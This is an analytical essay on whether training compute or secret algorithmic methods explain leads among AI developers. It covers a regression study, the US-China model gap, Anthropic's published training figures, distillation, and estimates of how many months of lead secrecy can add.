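*C* is the model's training compute, which they calculated with the usual rule of thumb. *β*₀ is a constant, and the other terms are:

- *β*, the effect of compute. The estimate is 0.79, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds by 2.2. That takes a model from 50% to 69%, or from 80% to 90%.
- *δ*, the effect of the release date, which stands for progress that all developers share. There are three periods of nine months to a year.
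- *ν*, the developer effect. Ten major developers have one each, and the rest form three groups by the size of their models.
- *ε*, whatever is left over. It is the difference between a model's actual result and the one that its compute, date and maker predict.

Any of the last three terms can be converted into compute, because an effect of size *δ* changes the score as much as multiplying compute by 10^(*δ*/*β*). For the latest period *δ* is 0.69, so a developer in the earliest period needed about 7.5 times as much compute as one in the latest period to reach the same score. That is an efficiency gain of roughly 3.5-fold a year.

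The frontier result compares the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%, with the best model of the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%.

| Source of the change | Change in log-odds | Same effect as multiplying compute by |
|---|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 | 5,000 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | 7.5 |
| Developer effect (OpenAI's compared with Meta's) | +0.3 | 2.2 |
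| The particular model | −1.3 | 0.02 |
| Total | +2.5 | 1,700 |

On these estimates, compute alone predicts a larger improvement than the one observed. The negative entry means that GPT-4.5 did worse than the equation predicts and Llama 2 did better.

Compute looks much less decisive across the whole sample. It accounts for 32% of the variation in scores, the developer for 14% and the release date for about 7%. The remaining 47% comes from differences between individual models. Even after allowing for compute, date and developer, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. On a test of hard mathematics problems, the figure was 186 times.

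### Why developers differ more on small models

Mertens and colleagues also looked for the major-developer model that scores at least 15% with the least compute. The first model to reach that score was Google's Flan-UL2, which used 10^23.1 FLOP. The one that used the least compute was Nvidia's Minitron 4B, with 10^21.4 FLOP, about a fiftieth as much. Shared progress and developer effects contributed about equally to this reduction. If small developers are included, the compute needed fell by a factor of 8,000.

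The contrast with the frontier comes partly from how the comparison works. When the score is held fixed, any reduction in compute has to come from efficiency, but even a tenfold efficiency advantage looks small next to a 5,000-fold increase in compute.

Another reason is that a developer can train a small model dozens of times and keep the best version, which nobody can afford to do with the largest models. A small model can also learn from a larger, better one, while a model at the frontier has no better model to learn from. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a network with 15 billion weights and training what remained to imitate the original, and the 10^21.4 FLOP covers only that last step. Microsoft has one of the largest developer effects, equivalent to 60 times the compute of a typical small developer, and its small Phi models learned partly from text written by larger models.

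So developer effects reflect much besides secret algorithms. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge this and include good datasets, teacher models and engineering skill in their definition of "secret sauce". They also found that developers of larger models tend to have smaller effects, but the trend is too imprecise to be statistically significant.

### Problems with the 80–90%

The compute figures are the study's biggest problem. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the size of their models, so for 16 models the study relies on estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai. The site's figure for GPT-4.5 comes to about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times what Mohri's team gave a year later for the largest training runs up to then.

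Mertens and colleagues knew these estimates were uncertain and repeated the analysis without them. DeepSeek-V3 then becomes the best model of the last period, with a score of 73.2%, and compute still seems to be the main reason for the improvement since Llama 2. But they put V3's training compute at 10^25.8 FLOP, which is the result of applying the rule of thumb to all 671 billion weights. V3 uses only 37 billion of them for each word fragment, so its real figure is about 18 times lower, or about four times Llama 2's. With that correction and the same value of *β*, compute accounts for roughly a quarter of the improvement instead of four fifths.

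The error also understates DeepSeek's efficiency. In the study, DeepSeek's efficiency is the lowest of the ten major developers, at only 2.3 times that of the small ones. That figure would rise considerably if the study counted only the weights that V3 uses for each token.

The percentage depends on an arbitrary choice of where to start counting compute. The study reports that compute explained 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's, and the published coefficients reproduce both numbers if the count starts at about 10¹⁸ FLOP. If it starts at 10²¹ FLOP, about half the compute used to train GPT-2, the results are 62% and 84%.

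A single value of *β* also hides a large difference between smaller and larger models. When Mertens and colleagues split the major developers' 122 models in half by size, *β* was 1.10 for the smaller models and 0.47 for the larger ones. With a *β* of 0.47, compute accounts for about two thirds of the improvement from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5, and shared progress for nearly a third. This seems a better estimate for the frontier than the headline figure, although it comes from only 61 models and still uses the doubtful compute figure for GPT-4.5.

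The developer effects are least certain for the companies people care about most. OpenAI's estimated effect is a factor of 10 over small developers, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2 to about 550. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI are just as uncertain, because the sample contains few of their models. The sample size of 809 models is also a little misleading, since many of them are modified versions of the same 211 base models.

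Finally, the study leaves out ten reasoning models, including o1, because its compute figures don't cover the time these models spend working on an answer. When they are included, training compute explains less of the progress at the frontier, though it remains the largest factor. The omission matters more each year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models.

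Compute still matters. Models at the 95th percentile of the sample used 1,321 times as much compute as those at the 5th, and across that range, models that used more compute clearly tend to score better.

### What a compute advantage is worth in months

A developer wants to know how long it will stay ahead, and a share of explained variation doesn't answer that. One can make a rough conversion with effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Suppose that everyone's effective compute grows *g*-fold a year and the leader has *k* times as much as a rival. The rival reaches the leader's present level after *t* years, where *g*^*t* = *k*. In months, the lead is

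12 · ln k / ln g

RAND, an American policy research institute, uses a threefold yearly gain from algorithms and fivefold yearly growth in training compute. Multiplying them gives *g* = 15, so a tenfold advantage equals a lead of about 10 months.

| Compute advantage | g = 3 (better algorithms, constant compute) | g = 15 | g = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 8 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| 5-fold | 18 months | 7 months | 6 months |
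| 10-fold | 25 months | 10 months | 8 months |
| 40-fold | 40 months | 16 months | 13 months |

The same compute advantage lasts longer when progress is slow. If compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a developer with ten times its rival's compute would be about two years ahead.

The formula assumes that both sides turn compute into results equally well, which the 41-fold spread among models makes doubtful. At *g* = 15, that spread corresponds to more than 16 months. Suppose that differences in efficiency follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale and that two developers are equally efficient on average. If one has twice the other's compute, the developer with less compute still produces the better model about 37% of the time. With a tenfold difference, this falls to 13%.

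These percentages are probably too high for frontier models. Part of the spread comes from errors in the compute figures and from models built for special purposes, and a rich developer can discard a bad model. Still, compute can explain most of the difference between a giant company and a university group but little of the order among four giant companies.

### American and Chinese models

The United States and China come closest to a test of the formula, because export controls have kept Chinese developers short of chips. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Neither Chinese company is the country's richest developer, so the gap between the two countries' leading developers may be smaller. If that gap is tenfold, Chinese models should be about ten months behind by the formula.

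Recent measurements of the AI gap between the US and China disagree. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) put it at up to nine months and pointed to export controls and a crackdown on distillation. But in October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that the performance gap was down to around 3%, the lowest on record. China Daily is a state newspaper, but Bloomberg's analysts saw the same trend. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that they put the gap at 6% in June, 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the year before.

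Both kinds of figure may be right. A gap of 3% in test scores could take a month or a year to close, depending on how fast scores are rising, and the gap shrinks automatically as the leading models approach full marks. A single release can also change the gap a lot, as the drop from 9% to 6% within a month suggests.

A lag of nine months would fit the formula almost perfectly, but the inputs are too uncertain for such close agreement to mean much. At *g* = 15, a nine-month lag corresponds to a 7.6-fold difference in effective compute, and a four-month lag, Patel's figure for openly available models, to a 2.5-fold difference. If the actual difference in compute is tenfold, Chinese developers have made up for a factor of between 1.3 and 4 by being more efficient.

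All these comparisons use released models, so they may understate the American lead. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an Anthropic model from November 2026 that the company uses only internally. It scores 186.3 on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, while Anthropic's best released model, Fable 5.2, scores 179.4. Anthropic's released models gained 9.5 points between June and November, and at that pace the internal model was three or four months ahead of the best released one. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too.

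#### Can efficiency close a tenfold gap?

Epoch AI argued in April 2026 that more efficient methods probably can't make up for having less compute. A more efficient method narrows the gap only if it helps the side with less compute more than it helps the other. If one side has ten times as much compute and both adopt a method that halves what they need, that side still has ten times as much.

Poorer laboratories might invent better methods faster. They have to be economical, and they lose less money if an unusual design fails, because their training runs are smaller. DeepSeek has produced several methods that others now use. But testing ideas takes compute, some ideas help mostly at large scale, and the richer companies can hire away good researchers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

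Copying the leaders helps a laboratory with less compute, but the leaders can copy it too, and more easily if it publishes its models. Researchers also move in both directions. Epoch AI expects distillation to help the most, and thinks it could make up for a several-fold difference in compute but not a tenfold one.

The argument seems right, though Epoch AI admits that the evidence is thin. The argument also allows for quite a small lag. A rival that makes up for a factor of five in a tenfold gap is still behind by a factor of two, but that amounts to a lag of only three months.

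The gap could easily grow. American companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, and they can use more and better AI agents in their own research. But Chinese companies can rent chips abroad or smuggle them in, and China's own chip production may catch up in the long run. Tang Jie, who runs Zhipu AI, has said that the gap may actually be widening.

### Developers with plenty of compute that fell behind

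Compute doesn't fully explain who is ahead, because companies with more of it have lost to companies with less in several cases. DeepSeek's V3 outscored every Meta model in the sample of Mertens and colleagues, although Llama 3.1 had taken 11 times as many GPU hours. Epoch AI thinks that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size, and guesses the same about Doubao Pro, from the Chinese company ByteDance.

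More compute did not always give OpenAI a better model. GPT-4.5, the model with the most compute in that sample, scores 137 on Anthropic's index, while o1, which OpenAI had released earlier, scores 142.5. Epoch AI's speculative estimate of o1's training compute is a hundredth of the figure that the study uses for GPT-4.5. Even if the true gap is only tenfold, OpenAI gained more from a new method than from a much larger network. Developing that method further brought another gain, with o3 scoring 149.

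Anthropic may be an example of a rich company that took a long time to get the full benefit of a widely known method. A recent entry in the long-running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) breaks down the Epoch Capabilities Index by company. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did not change then but roughly doubled in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic went through the same acceleration about a year later, and that AI agents need not have caused it.

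A year is longer than the ten months gained from a tenfold compute advantage. But the trend lines are based on few models, and METR, which had access to internal data, judged AI assistance the more likely explanation. Anthropic could also have been slow because it had less compute for large-scale reinforcement learning in 2024, in which case the delay would support the compute explanation.

xAI can be read either way as well. It started only in 2023, and within two years its models were good enough to compare with OpenAI's. It could hardly have caught up that fast without an enormous number of chips, though these didn't put it in the lead.

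### What Anthropic disclosed about its training runs

Anthropic, which has led the field for part of 2026, has published the most direct challenge to Mertens and colleagues. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), released figures on its models that companies normally keep secret. According to 机器之心, Kaplan attributes most of the growth in capabilities over the past few years to better algorithms, and considers a model's pretraining loss a much better guide to its abilities than its total training compute.

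Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had usually overestimated the models' training compute. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run.

This fits badly with the warning by Mertens and colleagues that progress at the frontier might slow significantly if compute grew more slowly. If a developer keeps its training compute constant and shared efficiency improves 3.5-fold a year, their equation adds 0.43 to the log-odds each year, enough to raise a score from 85% to about 90%. Between February 2025 and November 2026, however, Anthropic's best released model went from 140.5 to 179.4 on the company's index, a larger gain than OpenAI made between GPT-4o and o3. The scales differ, so this is only a rough comparison, and Anthropic hasn't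 said how much compute the earlier model took. But if the newer models stayed near or below 10²⁶ FLOP, compute can't have grown by anything like the 5,000-fold of the earlier period.

The word "most" allows exceptions, though. Vladimir Nesov, commenting under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), points out that the statement would still be true if the largest models, Mythos and Fable, had used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. He guesses that Fable 5 used about three times that. If so, Anthropic's very best models still needed the most compute.

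Anthropic also has an interest in the question. Some American laws use 10²⁶ FLOP to decide which models they cover, and the company wants the threshold lowered to 10²⁵. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the company believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, though it can't see their data. That claim suits a company that presents itself as clever rather than merely rich. But McCandlish admits that the disclosure helps competitors, and a false statement about training compute would be risky because several governments now watch Anthropic closely.

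The published losses give some independent support to the emphasis on methods. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had practically the same pretraining loss, 0.279, but scored 130, 133 and 140.5 on the index, so the improvement came from later training, mostly reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different texts, so one can compare losses only within a company. Reinforcement learning also takes compute, and the loss doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better methods rather than a longer run.

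### Do scale-dependent gains reconcile the two findings?

Mertens and colleagues credit compute with most of the progress at the frontier, while Kaplan credits algorithms. They could be dividing up the same progress differently. When a method's advantage grows with compute, the gain depends on both, and crediting it to one or the other is a matter of convention.

Suppose that every developer uses a new method whose compute-equivalent gain is (*C*/*C*₀)^*s*. Effective compute is then *C* · (*C*/*C*₀)^*s*, and its logarithm is

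(1 + s) · log C − s · log C₀

An equation with one slope for compute can't separate the *s* from the 1, so it attributes the whole gain to compute. In the earlier invented example with exponents of 0.10 and 0.12, *s* is 0.2, and the method's advantage grows 5.5-fold while compute grows 5,000-fold. The regression would count none of that 5.5-fold growth as algorithmic progress.

A company that tests its new methods against its old ones at the current scale would attribute the same gain to algorithms. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies run such tests every few months.

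The data contain faint signs of scale-dependent gains. If developers were adopting such methods between 2022 and 2025, the effect of compute should have grown over time. Mertens and colleagues found that *β* rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.77 in the second and 0.80 in the third. The increase is about what one would expect with *s* = 0.2, but it is smaller than its standard error and could easily be chance. Their separate estimates for large and small models point the same way. Shared progress was worth a factor of about 50 among the larger half of the major developers' models, and only 1.7 among the smaller half. The estimate for the larger half is very rough, though, and the smaller half may have had no shared progress at all.

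Scale-dependent gains may explain why the two sides disagree about the years up to 2025, but they explain 2026 much less well. A method whose advantage grows with compute gives nothing extra when compute stays the same. If Anthropic's runs mostly stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP, its progress must have come from new methods or better data. Some of those methods may work only above roughly 10²⁵ FLOP, which would keep smaller developers from using them, but the size of the run would no longer matter much among developers above that level.

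A better reconciliation distinguishes the compute used in one training run from all the compute a company has. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023. Training a few models with 10²⁶ FLOP each takes less than that. A large part of the spending goes to serving customers, and much of the rest goes to research.

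Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the link between research compute and new methods with a formula in which

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If research compute grew fourfold in a year, as fast as Anthropic's total spending, progress would be 1.9 times as fast even with the same researchers and no help from AI. METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI itself, but Tadepalli puts that share at less than half once research compute is included. The exponents in this calculation are guesses, but with any similar values, much of a company's algorithmic progress would still come from additional compute.

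Training compute would then be a poor predictor of who leads, and total research compute a better one. Anthropic and OpenAI fit this so far. Anthropic's spending has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, and over the same years Anthropic went from well behind OpenAI to roughly level with it. But two companies are a very small sample, and better models may be partly the cause of higher spending, since a company with better models earns more and can buy more chips.

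## How much lead does secrecy add?

Better methods put a developer ahead only while its rivals lack them. A company can try to extend its lead by hiding what it knows, but security costs money and slows research, so the extra lead has to be worth the expense and delay.

### The case for secrecy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued strongly for secrecy in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series. He predicted that within a few years algorithmic breakthroughs would "matter more than a 10x or 100x larger cluster" of chips. He guessed that American export controls had raised the cost of compute for Chinese laboratories about threefold, while American laboratories were leaking methods worth just as much. He wrote that anyone wanting to steal these methods could "just go to any SF party or look through the office windows".

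His factors of 10 and 100 come from a simple extrapolation. He took algorithms to improve training efficiency by half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2-fold, and expected American laboratories to be years ahead if they kept their secrets. Two years of such progress are worth a factor of 10 and four years a factor of 100. So the claim assumes that rivals will neither learn nor rediscover much for two to four years. (He expected other gains on top, so a somewhat shorter period might do.)

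He also had an argument that didn't depend on efficiency. Developers were running out of text to train on, and he thought no amount of compute would get them much further without new methods, such as reinforcement learning. A country without those methods would then be stuck, however many chips it had. He thought past experience was no guide because companies had published nearly everything until a couple of years before.

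Aschenbrenner's model for secrecy was the early research on the atomic bomb. In 1940, new measurements by Enrico Fermi suggested that graphite absorbed few enough neutrons to be useful in a reactor, and Leo Szilard pressed his American colleagues to keep such results secret. The secret was little more than a number, but German physicists got it wrong despite being well equipped, because they tested impure graphite. They turned instead to heavy water, which was very scarce. Historians disagree about how much this delayed them.

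Methods also stay useful longer than models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for RAND by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), compares the theft of a finished model with the theft of an "algorithmic insight", its term for a technique or piece of design know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper. A thief can run a stolen model immediately, but it soon becomes outdated, whereas they can use a stolen training method in every model they build from then on.

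Insights are harder to guard than models. A model is a set of files on a server, whereas an insight also exists in code, documents, messages and people's heads. Even the most valuable insights can be small. Experts at a RAND workshop said that something as important as the central idea of the Transformer could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. They rated leaks through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker.

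Aschenbrenner thought that AI companies could keep their methods secret, because only dozens of people need to know the details of any one breakthrough. He pointed to trading firms, which keep their secrets even though employees told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out their firm's advantage. But AI companies, unlike trading firms, sell the public access to models built with their methods, and anyone can study the models' answers.

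His forecast that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months is hard to judge. Chinese companies had reasoning models by January 2025, which is what he feared. But as far as anyone knows, they built them using published research, their own experiments and the news that OpenAI had succeeded, not through spying.

### What a secret is worth in months

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an insight's shelf life as how long it stays valuable to its holder. Shelf life can end because something better replaces the insight or because someone else discovers it. They think some insights give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. The concept is useful for estimating how much a stolen insight would be worth, though they don't make that estimate.

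The earlier formula for turning a compute advantage into months works for efficiency too. If everyone's effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a secret that triples efficiency gives a lead of

12 · ln 3 / ln 15 ≈ 4.9 months

and the lead disappears when rivals find the method. A threefold advantage in compute gives the same lead, but it lasts for as long as the leader spends three times as much. To stay ahead through secrecy, a company has to keep finding new methods as the old ones spread.

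Suppose a leader makes its algorithms three times as efficient each year, and each improvement reaches its rival after *L* years. The rival's methods are always *L* years behind the leader's, so the leader's are 3^*L* times as efficient.

| Time before the rival gets each method | Leader's advantage in efficiency | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3-fold | 1 month |
| 6 months | 1.7-fold | 2 months |
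| 1 year | 3-fold | 5 months |
| 2 years | 9-fold | 10 months |
| 4 years | 81-fold | 19 months |

A tenfold compute advantage gives a lead of about ten months. Secrecy adds as much only if the leader keeps a typical method to itself for slightly more than two years. OpenAI seems to have had reasoning models to itself for roughly one year, but that may not be typical, since outsiders never hear of the secrets that companies keep best.

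The table's figures are based on a rival that discovers nothing the leader lacks, which makes secrecy look more useful. If two companies keep different but equally valuable secrets from each other, neither gets ahead, and both do worse than if they had shared.

Security can also slow the company that imposes it. The strictest level that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe includes isolated buildings, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Aschenbrenner argues that a 10% slowdown would be worth accepting for the country, though perhaps not for a single company with domestic competitors. At the growth rates above, a company whose research runs 10% slower loses half a month each year against a rival at full speed. If the restrictions halved the pace, it would lose 2.4 months a year, and after two years the loss would cancel the benefit of keeping each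 method exclusive for a year.

### How much do insiders know?

Buck Shlegeris has tried to estimate how much people inside leading AI companies know that he doesn't. He compares a job at one of these companies, with all the private information that comes with it, to a crystal ball that shows him everything he would otherwise know some months from now. He guesses that the two would be equally useful if the crystal ball saw 2.5 months ahead. Company staff he asked gave a similar median, though he would like to see a proper survey.

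Shlegeris was asking what would help him make AI safer, not estimating how far ahead the companies' methods are, and most technical secrets are irrelevant to his question. He considers none of the published changes to language model architecture since GPT-1, OpenAI's model from 2018, important for understanding whether AI systems will do what people want. A competitor would care much more about those changes, because mixture-of-experts alone let Tian and Chen's team match an ordinary model with a seventh of the compute.

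His contacts at the companies also give him an unusually good starting position. The same job would presumably give an outsider in another country more than 2.5 months of foresight. But foresight isn't the same as lead. If every method reached rivals after 2.5 months, the leader's methods would be only 26% more efficient, which amounts to a lead of one month.

His reason for thinking that companies have little "secret sauce" is more relevant to competition. Models that anyone can download come from developers with less compute and worse data, yet they aren't far behind the best closed models. But he notes in a footnote that these developers probably trained their models partly on the answers of closed models. If so, their own methods are further behind than their models' scores suggest.

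### Secrets that work only at scale

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that to benefit from a stolen training recipe, a thief also needs compute, data and skilled engineers, or a buyer who has them. Compute matters most for the scale-dependent methods described earlier. In an example Davidson gives with made-up numbers, mixture-of-experts saves a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. At 15-fold yearly growth, the same secret would be worth six months to a company at the larger scale and less than two weeks to one at the smaller.

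Forethought suggests that each level of compute makes a new set of ideas workable, and that researchers explore those ideas more thoroughly as more of them have that much compute. If this is right, a company's secrets last longest when nobody else has as much compute.

In that case, suppose a leader has ten times its rival's training compute and both budgets grow fivefold a year. The rival needs 12 · ln 10 / ln 5, or 17 months, to reach the leader's present scale. If methods spread freely, it catches up with the leader's present models in 10 months, because better algorithms make up for some of the missing compute. Secrecy could therefore add about 7 months to the lead.

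Now suppose that nothing leaks, and that the rival can't discover any of the leader's new methods until it can run experiments as large as the leader's. Its methods and models are then 17 months behind, just like its compute, so secrecy has added seven months to a ten-month lead.

That is close to the most that secrecy could add to a tenfold compute advantage if rivals find each method as soon as they have enough compute. Many methods can also be shown to work in small experiments, and some leak, which shortens the lead. But rivals can take much longer, as Google and Anthropic did with reasoning models although they had enough compute. With equal compute, a secret lasts only until the other company tries the idea and sees its promise, which can take a day or several years.

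### A way around secret methods

Even if a company hides every detail of its training, rivals can still learn a good deal from its model through distillation. For example, a rival can collect good code written by the model and train its own model on it, without knowing how the company trained the original.

The Reuters report *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), published by AsiaOne, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents. In one case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers by OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used these to train an Alibaba model with 72 billion weights. They published the work in November 2024, only two months after o1 came out. A former Alibaba engineer said the approach appeals to companies short of chips because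 they can pay once for a difficult answer and then reuse it.

Epoch AI has tried to estimate how much compute distillation saves. DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's answers. To match their scores on a science test, ordinary models would have needed several times as much pretraining compute, and on a mathematics test, hundreds of times as much or more. The large difference between the tests suggests that distillation transfers narrow skills much better than general ability.

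The size of the student also matters. R1 scored 97.3% on the mathematics test and 71.5% on the science test. A student with 32 billion weights scored 94.3% and 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 83.9% and 33.8%. The smallest student reached most of R1's score on the mathematics test but less than half of it on the science test, where guessing earns about 25%.

Epoch AI's other evidence is indirect. The Olmo 3 models beat the best open models of their size after training on a sixth as much text, but distillation was only one part of how they were trained. GPT-5-mini is probably a much smaller model that OpenAI distilled from GPT-5. People preferred GPT-5's answers to GPT-5-mini's only about 56% of the time, although GPT-5-mini did considerably worse on some tests. From all this evidence, Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a broad range of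 abilities several-fold. If that means three- to five-fold, the saving is worth five to seven months.

Distilling a model doesn't take many of its answers, either. About 4 billion word fragments were enough to distill R1, and Epoch AI thinks the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude.

In September 2026, American authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers this the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was one factor among several, along with progress in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

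Both sides have a stake in their answer, and neither gave measurements. The documents show that distillation is common in China, but not how much of the best Chinese models' performance comes from it. Some of the examples have little to do with the frontier. In a February 2026 paper, for example, researchers used GPT-4o, by then almost two years old, to teach a small model to divide programming work among several agents.

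Epoch AI's several-fold estimate fits the more modest view better. If that estimate is right, distillation helps a lot, but a developer that wants a model to reason well on many kinds of problem still has to build practice tasks and run its own reinforcement learning. It also can't overtake the leader by copying answers. The leaders borrow from others too, and Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models.

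### Are secrets becoming more valuable?

Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's staff saw figures on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the compute for each, as well as test scores of unreleased models and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it contained "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

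Much of this material seems to have been measurements of progress rather than instructions for building anything. Such measurements could still help a competitor, in the same way as the news that reasoning models worked. A competitor could use a chart showing which kind of training is improving fastest to decide where to spend its computing power.

But a company loses little by redacting too much, so the redactions mainly show that Anthropic is cautious. Anthropic also gave some secrets away a month later, when Kaplan published its pretraining losses. OpenAI's chief scientist had already published the losses for models going back to GPT-3.5.

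A better reason to expect secrets to gain value is that research has sped up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates from METR's results that Anthropic's algorithms are improving about two to three times as fast as before. If the speedup is 2.5 times and algorithms previously improved threefold a year, they now improve by a factor of 3^2.5, or almost 16, a year. If training compute still grows fivefold a year, effective compute grows 78-fold.

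| | Algorithms improve 3-fold a year | Algorithms improve 16-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lead from keeping each method exclusive for a year | 5 months | 8 months |
| Lead from ten times as much compute | 10 months | 6 months |

So a year's secrecy could become worth more than a tenfold compute advantage, but only if rivals don't speed up as well. If their AI agents let them rediscover methods 2.5 times as fast, a method that would have stayed exclusive for a year stays exclusive for less than five months, and the lead it gives shrinks to the equivalent of a threefold compute advantage. For secrecy to be worthwhile, the leader may have to keep its best models from rivals as well as its methods.

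Companies have started to withhold their models to some extent. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected partners in April 2026 instead of releasing it to everyone. Rivals without access can't distill the model or use it as a research assistant. Outsiders also have a harder time telling how far ahead the leader is. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's estimated speed-up rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 once the figures included more of its internal models.

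However, a company that holds a model back gives up sales, which pay for chips. Shlegeris expects competition to push companies towards quick releases, unless one gets far enough ahead that it can wait. If one does, he thinks the gap between what insiders and outsiders know could grow a great deal.

### A lead of one to two years?

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) estimates that American models are at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. Anthropic thinks the United States may be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead", much longer than most current estimates imply, if it stops chip smuggling, prevents Chinese companies from renting American chips abroad and acts against distillation.

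The paper doesn't show how it arrived at this range, but it cites one study's estimate that America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector under stricter controls. By the formulas above, an 11-fold gap in training compute gives a lead of 11 months if methods spread freely, and 18 months if Chinese developers can't find new methods until they reach the same scale. The lower half of Anthropic's range is therefore plausible, provided the Americans can keep their methods secret. A 24-month lead would require a 25-fold gap even with perfect secrecy.

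Present conditions suggest a similar figure. If Chinese models are nine months behind and distillation saves them five to seven months, they would be 14 to 16 months behind without it. This assumes that they now get the full benefit of distillation and that it could be stopped entirely, which is unlikely when the models being distilled have hundreds of millions of users. Lower estimates of the present gap would give a shorter lead.

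Anthropic stands to gain from the policies it recommends, which would weaken its competitors and make it easier to act against anyone who copies Claude. Its account of what drives progress has also varied with the occasion. In May, when it was arguing for chip controls, it wrote that most gains in AI had historically come from using more compute. In December, Kaplan attributed most of the progress in recent years to algorithms. The two statements cover different periods, so they don't quite contradict each other.

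Even so, the paper agrees with Aschenbrenner less than one might expect. It describes algorithmic improvements as dependent on compute, since a company needs compute to find them, and as a multiplier of compute rather than a substitute for it. Its recommendations cover chips, exports and access to models, but not spies in the laboratories, gossip at parties or researchers who change jobs, which Aschenbrenner considered the main danger.

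### What data would settle it?

To compare compute and secrecy fairly, one would have to measure both for the same companies at the same time. If a leader has *k* times its rival's compute and its methods are *m* times as efficient, then

lead in months ≈ 12 · (ln k + ln m) / ln g

where *g* is the yearly growth of effective compute. The lead should be the time between the dates on which each company first had a model of a given ability, since release dates also depend on when a company chooses to sell.

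Companies have begun to publish some of what goes into *k*. In September 2026, Anthropic proposed that laboratories report how they divide their compute among different uses, and it gave a snapshot of its own figures. Such figures matter because total research compute seems to predict progress better than the size of a single training run does.

Nobody outside the companies can measure *m*. Published losses don't help much, since they aren't comparable between companies and leave out reinforcement learning. Davidson has asked companies to publish data on their algorithmic progress. An independent evaluator with access to several companies could train models with each company's methods on the same data and with the same compute. It would have to train them at several scales, or it would miss methods that help only in large runs.

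A high *m* still wouldn't prove that secrecy works, since a rival may know about a method and use it badly. For each important method, the evaluator would also need to know when each company first tried it and first got it to work, and what the company had heard by then. Comparing methods would give much more reliable results than comparing companies, because there are probably dozens of such methods but only a handful of leading companies.

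Sudden changes in what rivals can learn would be especially informative. If a company withdraws a model from a country and developers there fall several months further behind, distillation had been helping them a lot. If a researcher takes a method to a competitor and the gap between the two companies closes, secrecy had been maintaining that gap. If companies with equal compute remain equally advanced for years although one guards its methods much better than the other, secrecy adds little lead.

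Companies won't publish such records while the methods are still valuable, but they could deposit dated notes with an evaluator and release them after two years. By then rivals would have found most of the methods or replaced them with better ones. A company could keep its notes on the rest sealed, as long as the evaluator reported how many stayed sealed.
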